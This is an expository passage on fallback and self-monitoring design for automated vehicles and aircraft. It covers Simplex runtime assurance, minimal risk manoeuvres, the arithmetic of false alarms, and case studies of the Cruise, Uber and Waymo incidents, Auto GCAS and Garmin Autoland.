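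Slowing down helps less where everyone else is driving fast. A car doing 50 km/h on a motorway has plenty of time to react to what is ahead, but a lorry coming up behind it at 90 km/h closes the gap at 11 metres per second.

Human help takes time as well. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h covers 139 metres before it gets an answer. The EU regulation also limits what a remote operator may do. The operator can order a moving car to stop or change its route, but may not drive it. The car must be standing still for the operator to confirm a manoeuvre it proposes. In the EU, therefore, a car will often stop before it asks a person for help.

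Some dangers call for a bolder manoeuvre instead of a more cautious one. Arab and colleagues simulated emergencies at T-junctions, and evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases. In their design, the car returns to normal driving if the manoeuvre works and switches to limiting the damage if it doesn't.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Nobody can check every decision a learned driving system might make. Engineers can instead let the complex software drive and have simple, thoroughly checked software take over before the complex software causes harm. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Engineers now call Simplex and related designs "runtime assurance".

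Simplex has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller can do much less, but engineers can show that it keeps the machine within its safety limits from a known set of starting states. A decision module, also simple enough to check, switches between the two controllers.

The set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe is the recoverable region, *R*. A machine can be unharmed and already outside it. A car doing 50 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the decision module waited until the car had left *R*, it would switch too late. It should let the complex controller continue only if the machine is certain to be in *R* at the next check, whatever the complex controller orders in the meantime:

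Reach(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

Here *x* is the machine's current state, *T* is the time between checks, and Reach(*x*, *T*) is the set of all states the machine could get to in that time.

Suppose a branch has fallen across the wet road in the rain example, and the simple controller can only brake. The car needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The decision module checks every 0.2 seconds, and in the worst case the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The car would cover almost 3 metres in that time and then need nearly 28 to stop from its higher speed, so the module has to switch to the simple controller about 30 metres before the branch. If the designers set the switch at 26 metres, the car could be just outside that distance at one check and 23 metres away at the next. It would then hit the branch at more than 20 km/h.

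Simplex lets engineers use a complex controller without proving anything about it. They can retrain or replace it without redoing the safety argument, which depends only on the simple controller, the decision module and the recoverable region. A more capable simple controller can recover from more states, which gives the complex controller more freedom.

But the recoverable region has to match the car's real condition. On a dry road the car could stop in 21 metres, and a decision module that used this figure in the rain would switch too late. The arrangement also protects against bad decisions much better than against bad perception. If the decision module and both controllers rely on the same pedestrian detector, none of them can respond to a pedestrian the detector misses. The simple controller therefore needs an independent way to sense obstacles, such as the radar behind the emergency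 brake in Hartsell and colleagues' simulated car.

### Switching too late and too often

Detection and braking add to the delay from the decision module. Suppose the software needs 0.3 seconds to recognise that an image is blurred and 0.2 seconds to choose a response, and the brakes need another 0.5 seconds to take effect. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 metres before it starts to slow. Designers can speed up detection by averaging over fewer images, but the monitor then reacts to more random fluctuations.

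Those fluctuations can make a machine switch back and forth. Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated driving system whose operational design domain (ODD) ends when the network delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that value, the car may cross the boundary repeatedly, and some crossings may go unnoticed. Brettin and colleagues leave the analysis of such switching to later work. Each switch can itself be dangerous, because the new controller may have to take over halfway through a lane change it would never have begun.

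Control engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for imposing a restriction and lifting it. The car in the rain might slow to 40 km/h as soon as its camera range drops below 26 metres, but return to 50 only after the range has stayed above 32 metres for ten seconds. If the range then wobbles between 25 and 28 metres, the car slows down once and stays slow. However, it sometimes drives more slowly than necessary, for example when the range settles at 30 metres.

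The waiting time in this example applies only when the car relaxes a restriction. Waiting before imposing one is riskier, though EU rules permit something like it for cars that park themselves. An inaccurate position estimate may make such a car briefly appear to have left its ODD. Under the European Commission's March 2026 amendment, the car need not stop for this reason if it then confirms that it is still inside, and it may continue immediately. If confirmation takes two seconds, a car travelling at these systems' 30 km/h limit covers 17 metres. At 110 km/h on a motorway, it would cover 61 metres, so the same tolerance would be much more dangerous.

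### The minimal risk manoeuvre

When no lesser response is enough, the car has to stop. SAE J3016, the standard that defines most of the vocabulary of automated driving, calls the stopped state the minimal risk condition, and either a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to it. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets it there. J3016 does not cover emergency measures, such as stopping in the lane, for a system that can no longer perform its fallback.

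Brettin and colleagues argue that to minimise risk, a car has to compare the places it could reach. They therefore don't count braking without examining the surroundings as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere safe.

The international standard ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) covers how to carry out and test the manoeuvre. It classifies manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In a straight stop the car brakes without following the road, so on a bend it may leave its lane. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, refer to a draft second part of the standard that covers stops on the road shoulder.

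The EU regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to start a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD or when a failure prevents it from driving, and to aim to do so after an accident. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for what still works. The vehicle must also warn its occupants and other road users, for example with hazard lights.

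The regulation requires the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. At that rate, stopping from 110 km/h takes nearly 8 seconds and 117 metres. The limit protects people in the car as well as traffic behind it. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation normally caps the combined acceleration from braking and cornering at 2.4 m/s² but allows more in an emergency. A shuttle bus that brakes at 4 m/s² for a false alarm could therefore injure a standing passenger without hitting anything.

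The new UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its own lane or go as far as the nearest parking spot, which might mean leaving the motorway first. A draft amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one test table. The new wording is more accurate because a stop can reduce risk without minimising it.

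### Before the car may move again

Under the EU regulation, the car may leave its stopped state only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. After an accident, they must confirm that the car is safe to operate. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to take part.

Countries have different rules for getting a stopped automated car moving again. In Germany, the car proposes manoeuvres for rejoining traffic, and the remote operator checks them and can suggest an alternative. In Switzerland, if the automated system can't move the car, only a driver on the spot may do so.

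If a car's fault persists, the EU regulation lets an operator ask it to drive to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever abilities it has left. The regulation doesn't explain how this fits with the rule that the car must stay stopped until the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin find that the rules and standards give almost no detail on how to get a car out of its stopped state, and leave the procedures to each manufacturer's operating manual.

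The checks can also fail for the same reason the machine stopped. If a car stopped because of a dirty lens, its check may report the lens as clean because the dirt now covers it evenly. A remote operator may not be better informed, since most of the operator's information comes from the car's sensors.

### When stopping is dangerous

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to stop. Some arise within the car's operational design domain (ODD), such as a software error, a lost radio link, sudden ice or a passenger grabbing the controls. Others arise at the edge of the ODD, or because the designers never considered the situation. The reason affects what should happen next. A car that stopped for a cloudburst can continue when the rain passes, but one that has lost its power supply needs a tow truck.

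A motorway lane is usually the most dangerous place for a car to stop, because the speed difference between the car and the surrounding traffic is greatest there. The operator then has a strong reason to try to move the car to the shoulder, but doing so can increase the danger. The radio link may fail on the way, the faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may not expect it to move.

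The hard shoulder is usually the best place to stop on a motorway, but the risk there may still exceed the accepted limit, and it can rise as the traffic changes. Rejoining the traffic is also risky, because a car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs about 15 seconds to reach 110 km/h. Kröger and Brettin point out that an operator may therefore decide to leave a car on the shoulder even when it is fit to drive.

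Sometimes the risk is unacceptable whether the car stays where it is or moves. Kröger and Brettin suggest avoiding this by restricting the ODD to places where a stop would leave the car at an acceptable risk. A stretch of motorway without a hard shoulder might then be closed even to a car that can drive it well. Alternatively, the car could drive a little further and stop in a safer place, if its fault leaves enough time.

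Two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts covered five of the causes in detail. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. The method doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can reveal a dangerous sequence of events but not how common it is.

Frequency matters, though. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues that the acceptability of a stop should depend on how often stops happen, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. Suppose a car stops on a hard shoulder once in 1,000 hours of driving and waits there for two hours, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that somebody is seriously injured. Its stops alone then cause

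1/1,000 × 2 × 1/10,000 = 2 serious injuries per 10 million hours of driving

This figure is twice the illustrative target used earlier for all driving. If help arrives within half an hour, the figure falls to 0.5, although the car has not improved.

Stopping can also harm people who are nowhere near the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compiles public reports of vehicles that stopped and blocked ambulances, trams and other traffic, and argues that stopping works only if the surroundings can adapt to a stationary car. A car blocking an ambulance may have almost no chance of being hit, so a risk estimate based on collisions would count the stop as a success and omit the harm to the waiting patient.

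Tandon and colleagues propose that automated cars should learn to recognise police officers and firefighters, follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept remote guidance. That would help with the blocked ambulance, but not with a car that can't move. We can't estimate from their list how often stopping does more harm than good, because they selected cases in which stopping caused trouble.

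Regulators may not get the data to find out whether vehicles reach a mitigated risk condition in unsafe places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the UN rules, points out that manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach this condition but should have, and that they don't have to report when a vehicle reaches it in an unsafe place. The rules also don't define "unsafe place".

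### When a remote driver loses the link

Stopping is a more acute problem in remote driving, because a lost radio link leaves nobody in control. The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. In an earlier study, several of Brettin's co-authors simulated this fallback on an urban road with another vehicle following and concluded that it can be unsafe.

The harder a remotely driven car brakes, and the slower the driver behind reacts, the larger the gap needed to avoid a collision. Suppose the car and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the remotely driven car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 13 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needs to be about 25 metres. A distracted driver who takes 2 seconds to react needs about 20 metres even for the gentler stop.

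This is why Brettin and colleagues would allow remote driving only where a dedicated system can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. ISO 23793-1 instead requires the manoeuvre to be a function of the automated driving system itself. That system may be outside its ODD just when the manoeuvre is needed, as at the construction site described earlier.

Under their proposal, manufacturers wouldn't have to guarantee the radio link, which depends on masts and network traffic they don't control. A poor connection could still be a reason to drive more slowly. However, the dedicated system would have to handle the places that were too difficult for the automated one, if only to stop there. Remote driving could therefore no longer make up for everything the automated system can't do. Brettin and colleagues leave open possible exceptions for disasters and war zones, where leaving people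 behind might be more dangerous than driving without a fallback.

Other researchers have proposed keeping a corridor ahead of a remotely driven car free of obstacles, so that it always has room to brake. This does not account for a driver following the car.

### What false alarms cost

Every stop carries some risk, so a monitor that triggers too many stops can cancel out its own benefit. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous decision causes harm 10% of the time. In a million decisions, 100 are dangerous and 10 cause harm.

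Now the car gets a monitor that catches 95% of the dangerous decisions and stops the car each time. The monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe decisions, and one stop in 1,000 causes harm. On average, the 5 dangerous decisions it misses cause 0.5 harms, and the 95 justified stops cause about 0.1. The 9,999 needless stops cause about 10, as many as the car would have caused without the monitor.

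| Harms per million decisions | No monitor | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From dangerous decisions | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From justified stops | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| From needless stops | 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

The monitor with 1% false alarms makes the car slightly more dangerous, even though it catches nearly every dangerous decision. At 0.1%, it prevents more than four-fifths of the harm. It breaks even at a false alarm rate of about 0.94%.

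Real monitors can be much worse. Xiong and colleagues' alarm for the UniAD planner has a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of about 2.6%. With those rates and the other figures unchanged, the total would be about 31 harms per million decisions, three times as many as with no monitor.

The general rule is that a stop is worthwhile if

P(danger given an alarm) × P(harm given danger) > P(harm from stopping)

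With 1% false alarms, only 95 of about 10,100 alarms are justified, or 0.94%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of harm gives 0.094%, just under the 0.1% risk of stopping. (This assumes that a justified stop always prevents the original harm and that all the harms are equally severe.)

The risk of stopping varies from place to place, so a single alarm threshold would be wrong on most roads. On a quiet street the risk might be 1 in 10,000, and the car should stop for the same alarm that was not quite worth a stop before. In the fast lane of a motorway it might be 1 in 100, and the car should do something other than stop.

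Suppose the car slows down at each alarm instead of stopping. Slowing prevents only 80% of the harm when the danger is real, but it causes harm once in 100,000 times. The missed dangers still cause 0.5 harms, the dangers that slowing fails to avert cause 1.9, and the slowing itself causes 0.1. The total is 2.5, compared with 10.6 for stopping, although the monitor is no more accurate.

Designers can also require two alarms in a row before the car stops. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01% and detection from 95% to about 90%, resulting in a total of 1.2 harms. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so a reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Waiting for the second alarm also uses up distance the car may need for braking.

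### Where there is nowhere safe to stop

An aircraft in flight can't stop as a car can, so its fallback has to be controlled flight to a place where it can land. Suppose a single-engine aircraft glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends. If the engine fails at 3,000 metres, it can reach landing sites up to about 30 kilometres away in still air. At 300 metres, it can reach only those within about 3 kilometres. In Simplex terms, the recoverable region shrinks as the aircraft descends, so if the monitor switches to the simple controller only once a failure is certain, there may be no landing site within reach.

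A ship that stops its engines in a storm loses steerage and may turn broadside to the waves, where it is more likely to capsize. The better fallback is often to keep going slowly with the bow towards the waves. If the engines fail altogether, the time left depends on the distance to the coast. A ship that drifts towards rocks at 1 metre per second from 10 kilometres away has less than three hours. Brettin and colleagues cite work on an "operational envelope" for autonomous ships, which extends the idea of an ODD to include the abilities of human operators and the fallbacks available.

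The danger of stopping a surgical robot depends on the stage of the operation. Freezing the arms is sensible while the instruments are clear of the patient. If an instrument is holding a bleeding vessel closed, the robot should keep its grip. If an instrument is inside an organ that moves as the patient breathes, holding it rigid could tear the tissue, and so could withdrawing it automatically. The robot may need to let the instrument move gently with the organ until a surgeon takes over, so the surgical team has to be ready to take over throughout the operation.

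Wittmann and colleagues recognise the same difficulty for cars. At some boundaries, even the best reaction may not prevent danger, so designers have to count that danger as part of the residual risk. The problem is worse if a fault occurs while the system is already responding to a boundary. For example, a car might be slowing for heavy snow when its main camera fails, and a fallback that relied on that camera would no longer work.

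When a machine can't count on finding a safe state, it has to check before setting out that it could recover at any point in the trip. Aviation regulators require airlines that fly twin-engine airliners across oceans to plan routes that stay within a set flying time of an airport the aircraft could reach on one engine. A driverless car could follow a similar rule at a long bridge with no hard shoulder, and drive onto it only if it could still reach the other side after losing a camera.

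## What has happened in use: robotaxis and aircraft

Investigators have documented two crashes of automated cars in enough detail to trace the software's decisions to fractions of a second. In both, the sensors and computers were working normally. The software misjudged the situation around the car, and the prepared response either came too late or made the injuries worse.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

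Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. As they did, a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

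The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what the robotaxi's software did in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The software tracked the Nissan and the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her, then repeatedly lost track of her. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, because it detected something in the road ahead.

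The software then classified the collision by looking up where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. The car's body hid the woman from the lidar except for one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, rather than make the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal one.

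The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should have ended there. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the spot as a stopping place. A twentieth of a second later, the car set off again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

A check on the car's own condition finally stopped it. Cruise's software had five "degraded states", ranging from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the shift to the total loss of the main driving system. As the car dragged the woman, the rotation of one rear wheel stopped matching that of the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.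 Nobody had designed the monitor to detect a person under the car, so it produced the right response by luck.

Exponent found that the failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian made no difference to the dragging. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person. It misjudged where she was, so a better pedestrian classifier alone would not have kept the car still.

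Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. Koopman points to a calculation in Exponent's own analysis in which the car would have stopped in time if it had braked when she landed in the lane, 6.5 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 4.2 metres to stop. That leaves just over a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to react, which might be enough for a computer but not for a person.

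Exponent and Koopman disagree much less about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the software had enough recent information to suspect that it had hit a person and lost track of her, and that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation. The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

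Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours. If every such collision seriously injured somebody, this one defect would cause serious injuries at 2 to 20 times the rate set by the illustrative target used earlier, which was one per 10 million hours from all causes.

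California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise's staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The law firm Cruise hired found no intent to mislead, but it called this approach "fundamentally flawed".

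### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

The earlier crash involved a test car with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo, which was travelling at about 70 km/h through Tempe, Arizona, at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead. There was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US accident investigators, lists how the software interpreted her:

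| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
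| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it couldn't calculate a direction of travel. She had been crossing the road steadily for more than four seconds before the software predicted that she would be in the car's way.

The repeated changes were evidence that the software could not reliably identify what it was detecting, but the system did not use that evidence. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking at 2.7 metres per second squared. That is gentler than the 4 metres per second squared that EU rules set as the aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre.

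The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for a way round. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, got no warning when the delay began.

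By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

Besides delaying braking, Uber limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. The car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. If braking had started then, without the delay but under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. If the brakes had immediately slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 29 km/h.

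The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, which removed a second layer of protection. After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's functions, let its own system brake fully to reduce an impact, and changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

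### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis detected the dark traffic lights and had a rule to treat each junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road for replies. Waymo then suspended the service, told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

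A confirmation that takes seconds for one car can take much longer when hundreds of cars request one at once. As an invented example, suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, the waits are short. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a car that joins it waits half an hour. Each request may be sensible on its own, but the car's estimate of the risk has to include the current waiting time, which depends on the rest of the fleet.

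Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was starting out and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it would also remove a human check from some crossings.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that some of the stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult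 for a system that treats every car as independent.

Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could both cut power and damage roads, and blocking ambulances would then do more harm. Waymo was reluctant to discuss the scale of the December stoppages publicly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a January conference at which state officials asked about the stoppages.

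A smaller jam followed on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). To determine when to head for a charger, a car has to measure its battery charge and estimate how long a jam will last.

### Waymo and the closed ramps

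The cars in the power cut stopped too readily, but in June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they could fail to stop when they should. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports several incidents in which the cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

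A ramp closure can create a new boundary of the car's operational design domain overnight. The road surface, lane markings and stored map may look the same as the day before, and the car may pass every check on its own health. Only cones, barriers and temporary signs show that the car should stay out, and crews arrange them differently at each site. If the software doesn't recognise them as a closure, nothing triggers a fallback.

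The problem continued after the summer. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered the company's cars off its freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. California's regulators thus imposed the kind of restricted operating domain that a car with Colwell's design would impose on itself.

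Waymo also restricts its fleet in this way. Before heavy rain on 18 November, people used a weather forecast to reduce the number of cars on the road, and at about 11 a.m. Waymo paused its Bay Area service, as described in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car had blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. The early reduction lowered the exposure before any car met deep water, but it was not large enough.

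### What regulators now require

In July 2026, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews and gave them until the end of the month to make the necessary changes. Twin Cities News Talk's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) notes that Waymo was by then providing more than 500,000 rides a week and preparing to enter four more cities. Texas also responded to blocked crews, with new rules that require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

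An emergency plan can deal with problems that no single car can solve, such as deciding who answers the phone when a hundred cars stall. But it can only prepare for events somebody has thought of. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

### Pulling fighter aircraft away from the ground

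Automation has a better record in a much narrower job, keeping fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of the aircraft when a crash is imminent. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it, and F-16s began flying with it in 2014. It protects pilots who have lost track of the ground or have passed out in a hard turn because the acceleration drained blood from the brain.

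The software compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain heights. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It takes over only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. It loses 141 metres of height in the second it takes to roll upright, and about 300 more in the pull-up. With a margin of 50 metres, the system has to act about 490 metres above the ground. In the Simplex design's terms, the pilot is the complex controller and the pull-up is the simple one. The recoverable region is all the states from which the pull-up still clears the ground.

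Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would distrust a system that interrupted them. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first priority, not impeding the pilot the second, and preventing collisions the third. In flight tests, pilots tended to regard a takeover as a nuisance if they still had more than about a second and a half to recover by themselves. In the example, acting a second and a half earlier would mean taking over some 210 metres higher, where a pilot might still be flying as intended. The system waits until almost the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it.

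Uber's software also waited to avoid false alarms, but it waited one second however little time was left. Auto GCAS waits only while its recovery would still work.

The best-known save happened over Arizona in 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at more than 8 g, and his F-16 went into a steep dive under full power. Auto GCAS began the recovery at about 2,700 metres, when the aircraft was flying at roughly 1,200 km/h. The pilot regained consciousness during the pull-up, and the aircraft levelled out at about 1,300 metres. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which bought and built the system, credited it with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots. They made that count themselves, but the individual cases are unusually convincing because flight recordings show an aircraft heading for the ground and a pilot who isn't responding.

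### An automatic emergency landing

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft for the rest of its flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel and runway length, then flies there, announces itself by radio, lands and brakes to a stop.

Garmin confirmed that Autoland's first complete use in an emergency came on the day of the San Francisco power cut. A twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland switched itself on, and the two pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, chose to leave it in control. It landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt. The pilots were conscious and could have taken over, so the landing was a less severe test than a flight with no working pilot would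 be. One success is also weak evidence of how often the system would fail.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the danger well defined? | Was the sensing good enough? | Was a safe action available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, after the impact | No: a person under the car was a case the software handled badly | Partly: a side camera showed her legs | Yes, staying still |
| Uber | Yes, an object crossing the car's path | Yes for detection, no for classification | Yes, until about two seconds before impact |
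| Waymo, power cut | Yes, dark traffic lights | Yes | Often, but waiting in the road blocked others |
| Waymo, closed ramps | Poorly: closures vary | Unclear | Yes, before entering the ramp |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, flying into the ground | Yes, with an accurate map and position | Nearly always, pulling up |
| Autoland | Mostly | Yes in its one emergency | Yes, a suitable airport in range |

Uber's car detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, Cruise's cameras recorded the legs of the woman the car was dragging, and Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic lights, so poor sensors don't explain the road cases. The larger difference is that Auto GCAS handles only one danger, hitting terrain that doesn't move, and has one response that is right almost every time. A car has to identify which of many dangers it faces before it can choose a response, and pulling over, which suits a side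 collision, can be terrible after a frontal one.

Mistaken activations also do less harm in the air. A needless pull-up annoys the pilot but usually takes the aircraft into empty sky, whereas a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit by a lorry behind it. The comparison is somewhat generous to Auto GCAS, though, because the pilot does all the flying until the last few seconds. The system doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft, and it can't avoid a mast that is missing from its map.

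### Crash rates and unnoticed successes

Serious robotaxi crashes are rare. Waymo's researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The margin of error is wide because there were few such crashes. Cruise's October 2023 crash was its first in more than five million miles to injure a pedestrian. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) contrasts Waymo's safety record with a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The two are compatible because a car that blocks a fire engine doesn't add to the crash rate.

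Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this scale. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by December 2025. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

None of these figures isolates the effect of self-monitoring. Nobody investigates when a robotaxi slows down because its lens is dirty and then reaches its destination, or when it fails to notice the dirt and happens to meet no pedestrians. Official reports therefore leave out most of the monitor's successes and harmless failures. We can't tell even from the 7,000 crossings in the power cut how many of the cars' requests for help prevented a crash and how many merely held up traffic.

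Companies could estimate this by replaying recorded drives in simulation with the monitor switched off and counting the additional crashes. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behaved. Cruise used old driving data and simulations to estimate how often its collision software would repeat one known error. After about three weeks' work, the top of its estimated range was still ten times the bottom.

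## Limits of a machine's judgement of itself

Cruise's engineers had three weeks to study one known error, whereas a monitor in a moving car must catch errors within a fraction of a second, including ones nobody has seen before. Better sensors and faster computers would remove some obstacles, but others would remain for any machine.

### Shared blind spots

On a clear day in the bow-tie example, the emergency brake failed in 5% of the losses of control, which left 0.02 collisions a minute. If whatever makes the steering network fail often makes the brake fail too, so that the brake fails in half of the losses of control, collisions rise tenfold to 0.2 a minute.

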